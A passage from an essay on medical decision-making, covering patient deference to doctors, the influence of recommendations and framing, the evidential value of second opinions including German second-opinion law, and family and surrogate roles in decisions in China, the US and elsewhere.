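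*Knowledge is not power for patients* (Joseph-Williams, Elwyn and Edwards, 2014) reviewed 44 studies of what helps or stops patients taking part in decisions. In 36 of them, patients described an imbalance of power with their clinicians. Many thought a good patient was passive and did as the doctor advised. Some felt guilty about taking up a busy doctor's time, and some ended their appointments sooner when the waiting room was full. The reviewers concluded that many patients are unable, rather than unwilling, to take part. Most of the studies used interviews or focus groups, so the review shows what holds patients back but not how many of them feel this way.

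Doctors give a different account. In *Applying Theory of Planned Behavior to Understand Physicians’ Shared Decision-Making With Patients*, a survey of primary care doctors, 64.5 percent said that patients asking them to decide was an obstacle to sharing decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a patient who believes that choosing is the doctor's job may well ask the doctor to choose.

Other patients defer more out of habit than fear. In *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a German study based on interviews with 34 older patients, most assumed that the doctor would choose between treatments. A 73-year-old woman said that if decisions are important, "then he makes them alone anyway". In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a survey of 406 people with chronic diseases in Ethiopia, 87 percent agreed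 that they go along with their care provider's advice even when they disagree with it. The survey can't show whether they did so out of fear, out of habit, or because they had decided that the provider knew best.

Offering a choice can offend people. In *Shared decision-making in Cervical Cancer Care at Tikur Anbessa Specialized Hospital*, an oncologist in Addis Ababa described a patient whose doctor had asked her to choose between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The patient concluded that the doctor was too incompetent to know which was better.

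Giving such patients more information won't necessarily make them speak up. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2014), in *Power imbalance prevents shared decision making*, want hospitals to prepare patients by sending a booklet with the appointment letter. It would explain that patients are experts on what matters to them, that there may be no single right answer, and that speaking up won't harm their care. Existing campaigns encourage patients to ask about their options, but many patients first hear of these campaigns from a leaflet in the waiting room. Coaching sessions with a nurse or counsellor have had some success in trials, but they typically take 20 to 45 minutes per patient, which few health systems could afford. A booklet is cheaper, but it will do little good if the doctor gets irritated by questions.

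### How recommendations and wording change choices

A doctor's recommendation can move people away from a choice they would otherwise make. In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical problems in which one treatment was obviously best for their health. The doctor recommended that treatment, recommended against it, or gave no recommendation. Volunteers preferred the best treatment when they had no advice, but moved away from it when the doctor recommended against it.

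The volunteers may have been reasonable to follow the advice, because a doctor who advises against the treatment that looks best on paper may know something the description leaves out. But the experiment shows that recommendations can change people's choices, which is hard to establish in a real clinic.

Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues studied 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals (*Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, 2017). All the men were given a decision aid. Before seeing a urologist, they said which treatments they thought they might have if they turned out to have cancer, how interested they were in sex, and how anxious they were about prostate cancer. The researchers recorded the appointments and later checked which treatment each man received. They had the necessary records for 211 men.

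| What the urologist recommended most strongly | Men | Had surgery or radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiotherapy | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Monitoring and treatment equally | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Monitoring | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The men's earlier preferences did not predict which treatment they had, and neither did their anxiety or their interest in sex. The urologists' recommendations didn't follow the men's preferences either. Urologists recommended monitoring to only two of the 41 men who had leaned towards it. Recommendations depended mainly on a man's age and his Gleason score, which grades how aggressive the cancer looks under a microscope. Urologists asked about erections or sexual activity in 67 percent of appointments, but asked how important sex was to the man in only 12 percent.

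Deference isn't the only possible explanation. The men stated their preferences before they had a diagnosis, and a man who leaned towards monitoring might sensibly change his mind on learning that his cancer was a more dangerous grade. Some may have weighed the urologist's reasons and agreed with them. Guidelines at the time also discouraged monitoring for some of these men. But recommendations predicted treatment even after Scherr and colleagues allowed for age and Gleason score. And urologists could hardly take into account how much sex mattered to a patient if they rarely asked.

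A more recent study found much the same thing. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports that researchers sorted men into three groups by what they valued. The groups did not differ in how likely they were to choose active treatment, and only the doctor's recommendation predicted this choice. The men were satisfied with their decisions and had few doubts about them, but this is weak evidence that their doctors had considered their preferences, since the cancer patients who rated their doctors' communication highest were also more likely to expect a cure from chemotherapy that could not cure them.

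A recommendation also includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and doctors judge this differently for patients than for themselves. In an experiment with 698 doctors, some imagined that they had bird flu and others advised an imaginary patient who had it. Of those choosing for themselves, 62.9 percent picked the option with the higher death rate, while 48.5 percent of those giving advice recommended it. A patient may therefore get a different answer by asking "What would you do?" than by asking "What do you recommend?"

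Doctors can influence a choice without recommending anything. People tend to find an operation more attractive when told that 90 of 100 patients survive it than when told that 10 of 100 die, which psychologists call a framing effect because the two statements mean the same thing. A urologist could also call monitoring "doing nothing", or spend ten minutes on surgery and one on everything else. Seven of the studies Joseph-Williams reviewed described patients whose clinicians had not explicitly offered them a choice or had presented it in a biased way.

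### When delegation is an exercise of authority

In *The Practice of Autonomy*, the law professor Carl Schneider (1999) says he thinks bioethicists and lawyers have asked too much of patients. He accepts that many patients want to make their own decisions, but argues that most don't want to carry the full burden. The historian David Rothman resisted this in a review subtitled "Why This Is Not the Time to Bury Autonomy". But respect for autonomy doesn't obviously require patients to make every choice themselves. A client can authorise her lawyer to settle a case, and nobody thinks she has lost her rights by doing so. If patients couldn't hand decisions to their doctors, they would have less control over their care, because they couldn't choose who decides.

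*Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* proposes letting competent patients appoint their doctor as a fiduciary, who would decide for them and be required to act in their interests. The article argues that it doesn't matter if most patients would decline, because the arrangement would be voluntary. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* argues that following experts is often good reasoning, since patients can treat what a doctor tells them as evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. They lose some autonomy, though, if they greatly overestimate the doctor's expertise. A heart patient who defers because he thinks his cardiologist can't be wrong about stents is mistaken about something central to his decision.

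Patients exercise authority by delegating a decision only if they could have refused, knew there was a choice, and can take the decision back. Without these conditions, almost any silence could count as delegation. A patient who couldn't have refused has just given in, and one who didn't know there was a choice didn't know they were handing anything over. If the patient can't take the decision back, authority over it has passed to the doctor.

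A man who hears about three prostate treatments and tells his urologist "You choose" has delegated the decision, as long as he can still refuse the treatment she picks. She should check with him again before any step she can't undo, such as removing his prostate. A patient who was too ill to want a say should also get the chance to take over the decisions again when he recovers.

A man who says "You choose" before hearing anything about the options is harder to judge. He knows there is a choice, and he can legally decline to hear about the risks. But he still needs to know roughly what decision he is delegating. If he thinks the urologist is choosing between two similar tablets, he hasn't delegated a decision about whether to remove his prostate.

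Being able to refuse seems to matter even to patients who want the doctor to lead. *Shared decision making in surgery* describes a study by Mendick and colleagues of breast cancer patients who wanted guidance because they didn't trust their own judgement. Talking with the surgeon and being free to turn down a recommendation made them feel that the surgeon's decision was their own.

A patient who keeps quiet out of fear is in a worse position. He still has the legal right to decide, since nobody has threatened him and his doctor would have to respect a refusal, but she can't respect an objection she never hears. If he believes that objecting will get him worse care, he hasn't freely chosen to leave the decision to her, and the same fear will probably stop him from taking it back later. The doctor may have done nothing to cause his fear, but she can easily tell him that plenty of her patients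 choose differently and that she will look after him just as well if he does.

Patients who defer out of habit often don't know that they have a choice. The German woman who assumed that her doctor makes important decisions alone can't have delegated them to him. This doesn't mean doctors must make such patients decide. The woman in Addis Ababa learned that she had a choice when her doctor offered her one. If she had still wanted the doctor to choose, and felt free to reject the doctor's choice, she would have delegated the decision. The doctor might have avoided offending her by explaining that both treatments were reasonable and offering to recommend one.

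An open recommendation doesn't take away a patient's authority, even if he nearly always follows it. One man in the veterans' study chose monitoring against his urologist's advice because he could "not afford to miss work right now". *Shared decision making in surgery* also describes a study of 131 breast cancer patients, 61 percent of whom thought their health professionals preferred a particular operation for them but still knew the choice was theirs. Patients like these can treat the recommendation as advice and discount it if they think the doctor has overlooked something.

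Slanted wording is different because the patient doesn't notice it. He never meant to leave the decision to the doctor, and he thinks he has weighed the options himself, so he has no reason to question how she described them. He still seems to meet every condition, since he could refuse the operation, knows that he has a choice and can change his mind. No description is perfectly neutral, but a urologist can give the number of men who die as well as the number who survive, and describe monitoring as carefully as surgery. If she then wants to recommend one option, she should first ask the patient how much his sex life matters to him.

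## Can a second opinion let a layperson check an expert?

A man who suspects that his urologist has made surgery sound better than it is can ask another urologist. If the two agree, he will probably feel safer. If they disagree, he has to decide, still without medical training, which of them to believe.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when he can't judge the subject himself. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

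- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
- signs of bias or a personal interest
- the experts' track records

The man can't easily tell whether what a urologist says about his Gleason score is true, or how strongly it supports surgery. Both urologists are qualified, so their credentials don't help him choose between them. He can more easily find out whether either has a personal stake in his decision. Goldman cites a study of new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A surgeon who earns more by operating may also lean towards surgery without realising it.

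Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction later. A person who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Medical advice is harder to check this way. If the man has surgery and is alive 20 years later, he still won't know whether he would have done as well on monitoring.

### What agreement is worth

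A second doctor's agreement is useful evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first doctor when he is right than when he is wrong. She might meet this condition by examining the patient afresh or by checking the first doctor's reasons for mistakes. Goldman warns against simply counting how many people agree, because if a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his word.

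Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general. One reason to doubt it is that a doctor who simply follows a colleague may have chosen her because she is usually right. But a patient who wants to know whether his urologist has made a mistake this time learns little from a doctor who would have repeated it.

Suppose two doctors each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient's cancer has grown outside the prostate. Suppose also that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that each doctor is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 68 percent of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 94 percent of the time (64/68).

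If the errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both doctors are right becomes 0.64 + 0.16r, and the chance that both are wrong becomes 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| 1 (they always err together) | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The doctors in the bottom row always agree, which may look reassuring, but the second opinion adds no information. A patient can't tell which row describes his doctors. Two urologists may rely on the same mistaken biopsy report. Two cardiologists who both believe that stents prolong life in stable heart disease will agree with each other, as might two AI systems that learned from much the same text.

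Doctors may also hide disagreements. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, who avoided reporting minor differences from the first opinion to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

A patient can make it less likely that both doctors make the same mistake by going to a different hospital, asking another pathologist to re-read his biopsy, or seeing a different kind of specialist. In an American study that Jahanzeb summarises, urologists recommended surgery for early prostate cancer in 71 percent of first consultations and 91 percent of second opinions. Men who already wanted surgery may have been keener to get a second opinion. Even so, a man learns more if a urologist and a radiotherapist both recommend surgery than if two urologists do.

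If two equally reliable doctors disagree, each is as likely to be right as the other, however closely their errors are correlated. The man was 80 percent sure after the first appointment and is now 50 percent sure. If the second doctor is better, say right 90 percent of the time, and errs independently, he can be about 69 percent sure of her answer, compared with 90 percent if he had seen only her.

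### How often second opinions differ

In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), Van Such and colleagues looked back at 286 patients whose primary care clinicians had referred them to the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12 percent of cases, refined it in 66 percent and was distinctly different in 21 percent.

Clinicians often refer patients because they are unsure what is wrong, so the 12 percent figure isn't the chance that an ordinary diagnosis is right. A clinician who writes "abdominal pain" and leaves a specialist to find the cause hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In a press release, Mayo Clinic equated the rate of disagreement with the rate of diagnostic error, which assumes that its own doctors were always right.

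Diagnoses seem to change less often when patients seek the second opinion themselves. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. In those that reported whether the diagnosis changed, second doctors confirmed 50 to 57 percent of diagnoses and changed 13 to 15 percent. Advice about treatment changes more often. Among 188 Dutch patients with lung cancer, the second opinion differed from the first on the diagnosis in 9 percent of cases and on the treatment in 37 percent.

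Greenfield and colleagues also say that disagreements could have had a major effect on patients in up to 58 percent of cases. That figure comes from the same lung cancer study, but it is a percentage of the 91 disagreements. Jahanzeb gives the share of all cases as 28 percent.

*Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014) found that second opinions typically confirm the first, but that 10 to 62 percent bring a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. For cancer, Jahanzeb cites a range of 12 to 69 percent. An individual patient can't learn much about his own chances from ranges this wide.

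The rates of disagreement vary widely, partly because researchers studied such different cases. Pathologists who re-read 6,000 samples from several organ systems changed 1.4 percent of the diagnoses, according to *Changes in multidisciplinary team decisions*. In *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, specialists who re-read samples from the mouth and jaw had major disagreements with 43 percent of the diagnoses. In one study of prostate biopsies, the diagnosis changed in 41 percent of cases when the urologist had requested the second reading and in 25 percent when the patient had, presumably because urologists sent the samples they had doubts about.

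The same problem affects spinal surgery. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* found two studies that compared diagnoses. The doctors agreed in 53 percent of cases in one study and 96 percent in the other. In the first study, the second opinion confirmed the need for surgery in only 34 percent of the patients for whom a surgeon had recommended it.

### Which opinion was right?

A changed diagnosis helps the patient only if the new one is better, and researchers seldom check. Payne and colleagues say that the accuracy of second opinions on follow-up is "generally unknown". The study of mouth and jaw samples treated the specialist's diagnosis as definitive. Patients aren't always convinced either. In *Evaluation of Outcomes From a National Patient-initiated Second-opinion Program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015), 95 percent of participants were satisfied with the experience, but only 61 percent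 planned to follow the second expert's advice.

Some studies compare first opinions with an outside standard. In *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions*, a German cancer centre checked the first doctors' recommendations against national guidelines. Jahanzeb reports that 54.5 percent of the recommendations complied fully, 13.2 percent partly and 6.8 percent not at all. This is better evidence than disagreement alone, although the centre that gave the second opinions also judged the first ones.

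Later events can also settle the question. Jahanzeb describes an American study of women who asked for a second reading of their breast scans. The first reading had missed 35 percent of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed. The women with those missed cancers clearly benefited from the second reading, but a full assessment would also count the women for whom it led to a needless biopsy.

### Who gets a second opinion

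Patients who seek second opinions tend to be better educated, richer and more likely to live in cities, according to Greenfield and colleagues. In American and Australian studies of cancer patients, those without health insurance were much less likely to get one. Among American women with a very early form of breast cancer, Spanish-speaking Latinas got second opinions less often than white women or Latinas who spoke English.

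Many more people want a second opinion than get one. Jahanzeb cites a survey in which 79 percent of Japanese hospital patients said they would be willing to seek one for cancer. Only 1.6 percent of more than 2.6 million Japanese cancer patients did. Fees and deference to doctors may explain some of the gap. In an older German survey, 94 percent of patients wanted the option of a second opinion, but only 20 percent knew they had it. Some patients also fear offending their doctor or disagreeing with her. A chatbot is a tempting substitute because it is cheaper and can't take offence.

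### From a right to a requirement

Insurers have their own reasons to want second opinions. The first organised programme began in the United States in the 1970s and covered elective surgery, according to *Analysis of second opinion programs*. Many studies of these programmes date from the 1970s and 1980s, and second opinions have reduced the number of operations. But as with decision aids, a fall in operations doesn't show whether the right patients avoided them.

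Germany gives patients with statutory health insurance the right to a free second opinion before certain planned operations. The right covers operations that doctors may be recommending too readily, a concern based mainly on growth in how often they are performed. The second doctor needs long experience in the specialty and may not perform the operation herself. These rules save the patient from investigating the doctor's credentials and remove one obvious personal reason for the doctor to recommend the operation.

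The right to a second opinion began in December 2018 with hysterectomies and tonsil operations, and has since grown. In August 2026 the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which sets the rules, decided to add heart catheterisation, including the fitting of stents. Under G-BA's *Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Richtlinie zum Zweitmeinungsverfahren (Zm-RL)* (2026), the second doctor should check whether non-invasive tests could be used instead. If a stent and bypass surgery are both options, a cardiologist and a heart surgeon should advise the patient together, so that the patient also hears from a doctor who doesn't fit stents.

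Many patients never learn enough about their right to a second opinion to use it. *Does the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?* (May, Könsgen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 102 patients whose doctors had recommended an operation the directive covers. Doctors had told 73.5 percent of them about the right, but only 31.4 percent where to find an authorised doctor. Of the 26 patients interviewed, 13 had sought a second opinion, all informally. One interviewee heard about the right only at her follow-up appointment after surgery. The patients' own doctors had recruited them for the study, so these doctors were probably more aware of the right than most.

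May and colleagues also note that the scheme leaves out cancer, on the grounds that cancer operations are more urgent and harder to avoid. But surgery for early prostate cancer is often neither urgent nor hard to avoid. A German patient with early prostate cancer can still see another urologist, but he has to find one and judge their independence himself.

A law passed in July 2026 goes further. Under Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Stabilisierung der Beitragssätze in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (2026), surgeons will be entitled to payment from the insurer for some operations only if they have proof that the patient got a second opinion. G-BA must name the first such operation by 31 March 2027. Doctors who recommend such an operation will have to warn patients that without this proof they must pay for it themselves.

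This should get doctors to mention second opinions much more often. The patient only has to show that she got one, not that the second doctor agreed, so she still makes the decision. But the law is meant to hold down insurance contributions, and a patient who is already sure must now find another doctor or pay. That burden seems small if appointments are easy to get, but larger for someone in pain who lives far from a specialist.

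### Choosing between two doctors

A patient whose two doctors disagree can ask a third. If all three are right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the third opinion raises his chance of having the right answer from 50 percent to 80 percent, the same as after he saw only the first doctor. Another opinion also takes time. In *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, half the patients had waited more than 97 days between their last appointment with a previous doctor and the second opinion.

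He could instead ask each doctor to answer the other. Goldman argues that if one expert can rebut her rival's points and the rival can't rebut hers, a novice has some reason to think she knows more, even if he can't check the rebuttals. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because a practised debater has both. Most patients would also find it hard to confront their doctor with a colleague's criticism. Asking "What would you say to a doctor who recommended monitoring?" may be easier.

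Many patients probably just follow the doctor they trust more. In an Israeli survey that Greenfield and colleagues describe, 91 percent of people who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. In another study, 51 percent of patients thought the second doctor communicated better and 41 percent found that doctor friendlier. Friendliness and clear communication are good reasons to choose a doctor, but they are weak evidence that the doctor is right.

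The man's two urologists may accept the same figures for death, spread and incontinence but still disagree about treatment. One may recommend surgery because she dreads the cancer spreading, while the other recommends monitoring because he dreads the side effects. The man can find this out by asking each of them what they most want to avoid. If that is all they disagree about, he doesn't need to work out which of them is right, because neither is better placed to settle it than he is. If his first urologist never mentioned monitoring, as English law may allow, he also learns from the second opinion that he has a choice.

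## What happens when families decide with or for the patient?

The man with prostate cancer doesn't have to choose alone between his urologists. His wife can come to his appointments, write down what he is too frightened to take in, and ask about erections if he is too embarrassed to. She can also argue with him about the choice, but he still makes the decision and can ignore her advice.

In other families, the patient and relatives decide together, and the patient may not be able to overrule the others. A doctor can easily assume that such a family is only helping the patient decide, because a relative may do most of the talking in either case. If a stroke leaves a patient unable to decide anything, a surrogate has to decide for him.

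### Who should hear the diagnosis?

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior centres in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about an imaginary patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured.

| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
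|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that he will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Fifty-seven percent of Korean Americans and 45 percent of Mexican Americans thought the family should decide about life support. In every group, at least 90 percent thought the doctor should tell the family the truth.

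Here too, people who wanted the truth didn't always want to make the final decision. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely than other Mexican Americans to favour telling the patient about the cancer (83 percent compared with 60 percent). But they were no more likely to think the patient should decide about life support.

The survey is thirty years old and covered only older people in one city. It also asked about somebody else's cancer, and a woman who would protect her husband from bad news may want to hear her own. Even so, the differences within each group are as useful to a doctor as those between groups. Nearly half of the Korean Americans wanted the patient to know, so a doctor who guessed from a surname would often be wrong. Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask each patient whether he wants to hear the news and make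 the decisions himself, or leave both to his family.

Hiding a diagnosis was once common in the United States, as it has been in Asia and Latin America. In 1961, 90 percent of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97 percent had a policy of telling them.

More recent work finds that families still play a central role in decisions in several countries. *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans*, a 2025 review, describes a study of a Korean intensive care unit where the adult child with the most money or emotion invested in the decision often made it. In China, Xu and Yuan surveyed 368 young doctors in 2024. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* (Chen and Ye, 2026) reports that these doctors routinely informed relatives instead of competent patients, especially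 older ones, and usually agreed when relatives asked them to withhold information. In Saudi Arabia, according to *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, relatives feel a religious and cultural duty to take over a sick person's responsibilities, and patients frequently let them. These common practices are weak evidence of what patients want, though, particularly if nobody asks the patients.

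### Chinese law and the family's signature

In 1982, China's Ministry of Health required a patient's family or employer to sign before most operations, but didn't require the patient's own agreement. Zhai (2025), in *Improving Chinese patients’ autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks*, traces how this changed. A 1994 regulation required both the patient's consent and a relative's signature. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain the risks and alternatives to the patient before surgery and obtain the patient's express consent. They turn to close relatives only if explaining to the patient is "impossible or inappropriate", in the translation by China Justice Observer.

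Explanation is clearly impossible when a patient is unconscious, but the Code doesn't define "inappropriate". Chen and Ye argue that doctors use the word to bypass patients who are merely old or anxious, or whose relatives don't want them to know.

A 2007 case shows what could happen when hospitals depended on a relative's signature. Li Liyun, 22 and nine months pregnant, arrived at a Beijing hospital with severe pneumonia. She and her partner, Xiao Zhijun, were migrant workers who sometimes went three days without food, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poverty, lack of information fatal for Chinese woman, baby*. Doctors recommended an immediate caesarean. Xiao believed a street vendor who had told him the baby wasn't due for weeks, and he suspected the doctors of inventing a reason to charge him for an expensive operation.

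In *Patient privacy and autonomy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital offered to operate for free. After Li fell into a coma, the hospital needed Xiao's signature, and doctors spent three hours trying to persuade him to sign. He wrote on the form that he refused the caesarean and would bear the consequences. The hospital asked its superiors for permission to operate without him, had a neurologist assess his mental state, and got the police to look for Li's family. Li and the baby died.

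Her parents sued. According to Shanghai Daily's *Hospital cleared of pregnant woman's death*, a forensic report found flaws in the hospital's care but concluded that these flaws had not caused her death. The courts rejected the claim.

Lawmakers then added an emergency clause, which some lawyers named after Xiao. It lets the head of a hospital approve urgent treatment if doctors cannot obtain the opinions of the patient or close relatives. Read literally, the clause might not have helped Li, since Xiao had given his opinion in writing. Xiao would have less standing today, because the Civil Code's list of close relatives, as Chen and Ye give it, includes spouses but not unmarried partners.

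In 2017, a 26-year-old woman named Ma was in labour at a hospital in Yulin and, unlike the patient in Li's case, could still speak for herself. She had signed a form authorising her husband to make her medical decisions, but she repeatedly asked for a caesarean. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the hospital said that her family had refused the operation and that it could not act without her husband's consent, while he said that he had agreed and that a doctor had called it unnecessary. Ma fell to her death from the labour ward.

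Nobody has settled which account is true. If the hospital's is, the hospital treated Ma's form as permanently giving up her authority, even though her repeated requests for a caesarean were a fairly clear way of taking back the decision she had delegated.

### The Confucian case for family authority

Ruiping Fan, in *A Confucian View of Informed Consent and the Issue of Vaccination* (2018), defends giving the final say to the whole family, including the patient. In Confucian thought, he explains, nobody can be fully human alone. The character for *ren*, the central virtue, combines "person" with "two". Fan regards the family, rather than the individual, as the unit that governs itself. One member's illness is a problem for the whole family, because they pay for the patient's care, look after him and are morally responsible for him. They also question the doctors for him so that he can rest.

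Fan would limit relatives' power. He thinks patients should join in the family's discussions, and he rejects decisions by doctors alone. He would let relatives keep a patient out of a research trial but not make him enter one. If they want to hide a diagnosis, he thinks the doctor can normally agree. But she must speak to the patient directly if the relatives show no sign of caring about each other, or if their wishes are egregiously at odds with his medical interests.

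Fan thinks a patient's doctors and family should override his refusal of treatment if they agree that refusing is against his medical interests.

Fan replies to this objection by arguing that people can use their autonomy to accept an authority, as members of a religion do, and that people in the Confucian tradition have accepted the authority of the family. This is a good defence of letting the family decide when a patient says, "Ask my son," but it doesn't work when the patient says no, because if the family's authority depends on his acceptance, he should be able to withdraw that acceptance. Fan doesn't allow this once the doctors side with the family.

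Fan could answer that people still have family duties when they find them inconvenient. A father who refuses treatment may leave his children to nurse him through a worse illness, or to grow up without him. That gives them a strong claim to be heard, and perhaps a right to be angry with him, but it doesn't obviously entitle them to impose surgery on him.

Some defenders of shared family decisions deny that the patient gives anything up. *家庭成員共同決定*, a Chinese article on "family co-determination", argues that joint decisions protect the individual's interests as well as the family's harmony. Joint decisions probably do protect both in most families, but the theory matters in the cases where they don't.

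### Relational autonomy

Relational autonomy is the view that people form and exercise their own choices through relationships. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together feminist versions of it in their 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy*. People learn from others how to weigh up a choice and trust their own judgement, and they can lose that trust if everyone around them treats their opinions as worthless. So a doctor may do more for a woman's autonomy by inviting her sister in than by handing her a page of figures and leaving her alone to think.

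Fan's *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint* argues that a person's autonomy is tied to the family's, which sounds close to relational autonomy. But Fan gives the authority to the family, whereas relational autonomy leaves it with the patient and focuses on what support she needs to use it.

Suppose a woman wants to refuse chemotherapy, but her husband and sons want her to have it. If her doctors agree with her family, Fan would let the doctors treat her. A doctor who accepts relational autonomy would first ask whether she has talked to anyone who isn't terrified of losing her, and whether she is refusing because she thinks she is a burden. If she has thought about these questions and still refuses, the doctor would respect her decision.

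Some supporters of relational autonomy accept any choice that a person has reflected on properly. Others, including Stoljar, doubt that a choice is autonomous if it depends on oppressive ideas the person has absorbed, such as the idea that a wife shouldn't decide things. They may be right about where the choice came from, but a doctor who acted on that doubt could overrule the women the theory is meant to help. It seems safer to use relational autonomy to work out what help to offer a patient than to decide whether her refusal counts.

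### When relatives apply pressure or hide the truth

*Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a young Latina immigrant with terminal cancer whose male relatives dominated the decisions and limited what doctors could discuss with her. Fan's safeguard applies when relatives don't seem to care about each other, so it would miss many families like this one, where controlling relatives often care a great deal. Her doctor should instead find out whether she could disagree with them and still count on their help. That can't be done with the men in the room, so the doctor needs to see her alone, with an interpreter from outside the family if she needs one.

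A patient may keep quiet about pressure from her family, particularly if she depends on her relatives for money or a home. Not all such pressure is coercion. A man who agrees to surgery because his daughter wept has still made a choice, though he might not have agreed otherwise.

Families who conceal a diagnosis usually say the truth would take away the patient's hope. *Cultural Differences in Patients’ Preferences for Paternalism* cites a study in which Indian, Filipino, Chinese and Italian families called the Western way of telling people about a terminal illness "too abrupt", "terrifying" and "blunt". Those complaints support breaking the news more gently at least as much as they support hiding it.

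Concealment also differs from other kinds of family involvement because a patient who doesn't know he has cancer can't have chosen to let his family decide about it. Fan would let a patient take part if he strongly wants to, but a patient can hardly insist on taking part in a decision he doesn't know about.

Doctors sometimes override the family without asking the patient either. *Cultural Differences in Patients’ Preferences for Paternalism* also describes Mrs Y, a 60-year-old Japanese American woman who went to an emergency room with a fever and bruises. Her family insisted on withholding her leukaemia diagnosis. The doctors told her anyway because they thought it essential that she make her own decisions. Some patients in her position would have preferred to leave everything to their families.

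CancerNetwork describes the case of Mrs K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer. When her family was away, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know what was happening. Her family wanted the doctors to give information only to her husband, who would decide with his rabbi what she should hear. Unlike Mrs Y, whose doctors never asked whether she wanted to know, Mrs K. M. has already said that she does, so her doctors should tell her.

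Asking a patient "Would you like to know your results?" can suggest that the news is bad. Doctors can partly avoid this by asking every patient before the tests, when nobody knows the results yet.

Relatives also disagree. Chinese law doesn't rank them, and Chen and Ye describe two proposals for a ranking. One follows the order of inheritance, with spouses, children and parents together at the top. The other follows the order of guardianship and puts spouses ahead of parents and children. Under either, a hospital would know whose signature to get, but not which relative is right. The problem is worse for Fan than for Chinese lawyers, because a divided family has no single decision for the doctor to respect. If the doctor settles the disagreement by choosing what she thinks is medically best, she regains the power that Fan wanted to take from doctors. Under relational autonomy, a patient with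 capacity settles it himself.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the order of standards that many Western countries follow when a patient has lost capacity. If the patient left written instructions, called an advance directive, the surrogate should follow them. If not, she should use substituted judgement, choosing what he would have chosen. If she knows too little about him to do that, she should act in his best interests.

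Suppose a stroke leaves the man with prostate cancer in a coma, and only a ventilator keeps him alive. His wife wants more time with him, but he often said that he would hate to live on a machine. Substituted judgement requires her to make the choice he would have made, even if she would prefer another. A best-interests decision would depend on his chance of recovery, his discomfort and what more life could offer him.

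British law combines the two standards, so a decision about his best interests has to take his wishes into account. In England, his wife could make the decision only if he had formally appointed her to do so. Otherwise his doctors or a court would decide, and the doctors would have to consult her where practicable.

The best-interests standard matters especially for patients who have never been able to form a view about treatment. Zhai describes a 2005 case in Nantong in which the head of a welfare home had doctors remove the uteruses of two girls with mental disabilities because their periods made them harder to look after. The home was the girls' guardian, but it acted in its own interests, which neither standard permits.

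### How well surrogates predict

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of whether surrogates know what patients want. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, then separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The studies included 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 matched responses.

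*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want 68 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 63 to 72). They were more accurate about situations involving the patient's current health (79 percent) than about those involving dementia (58 percent). Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

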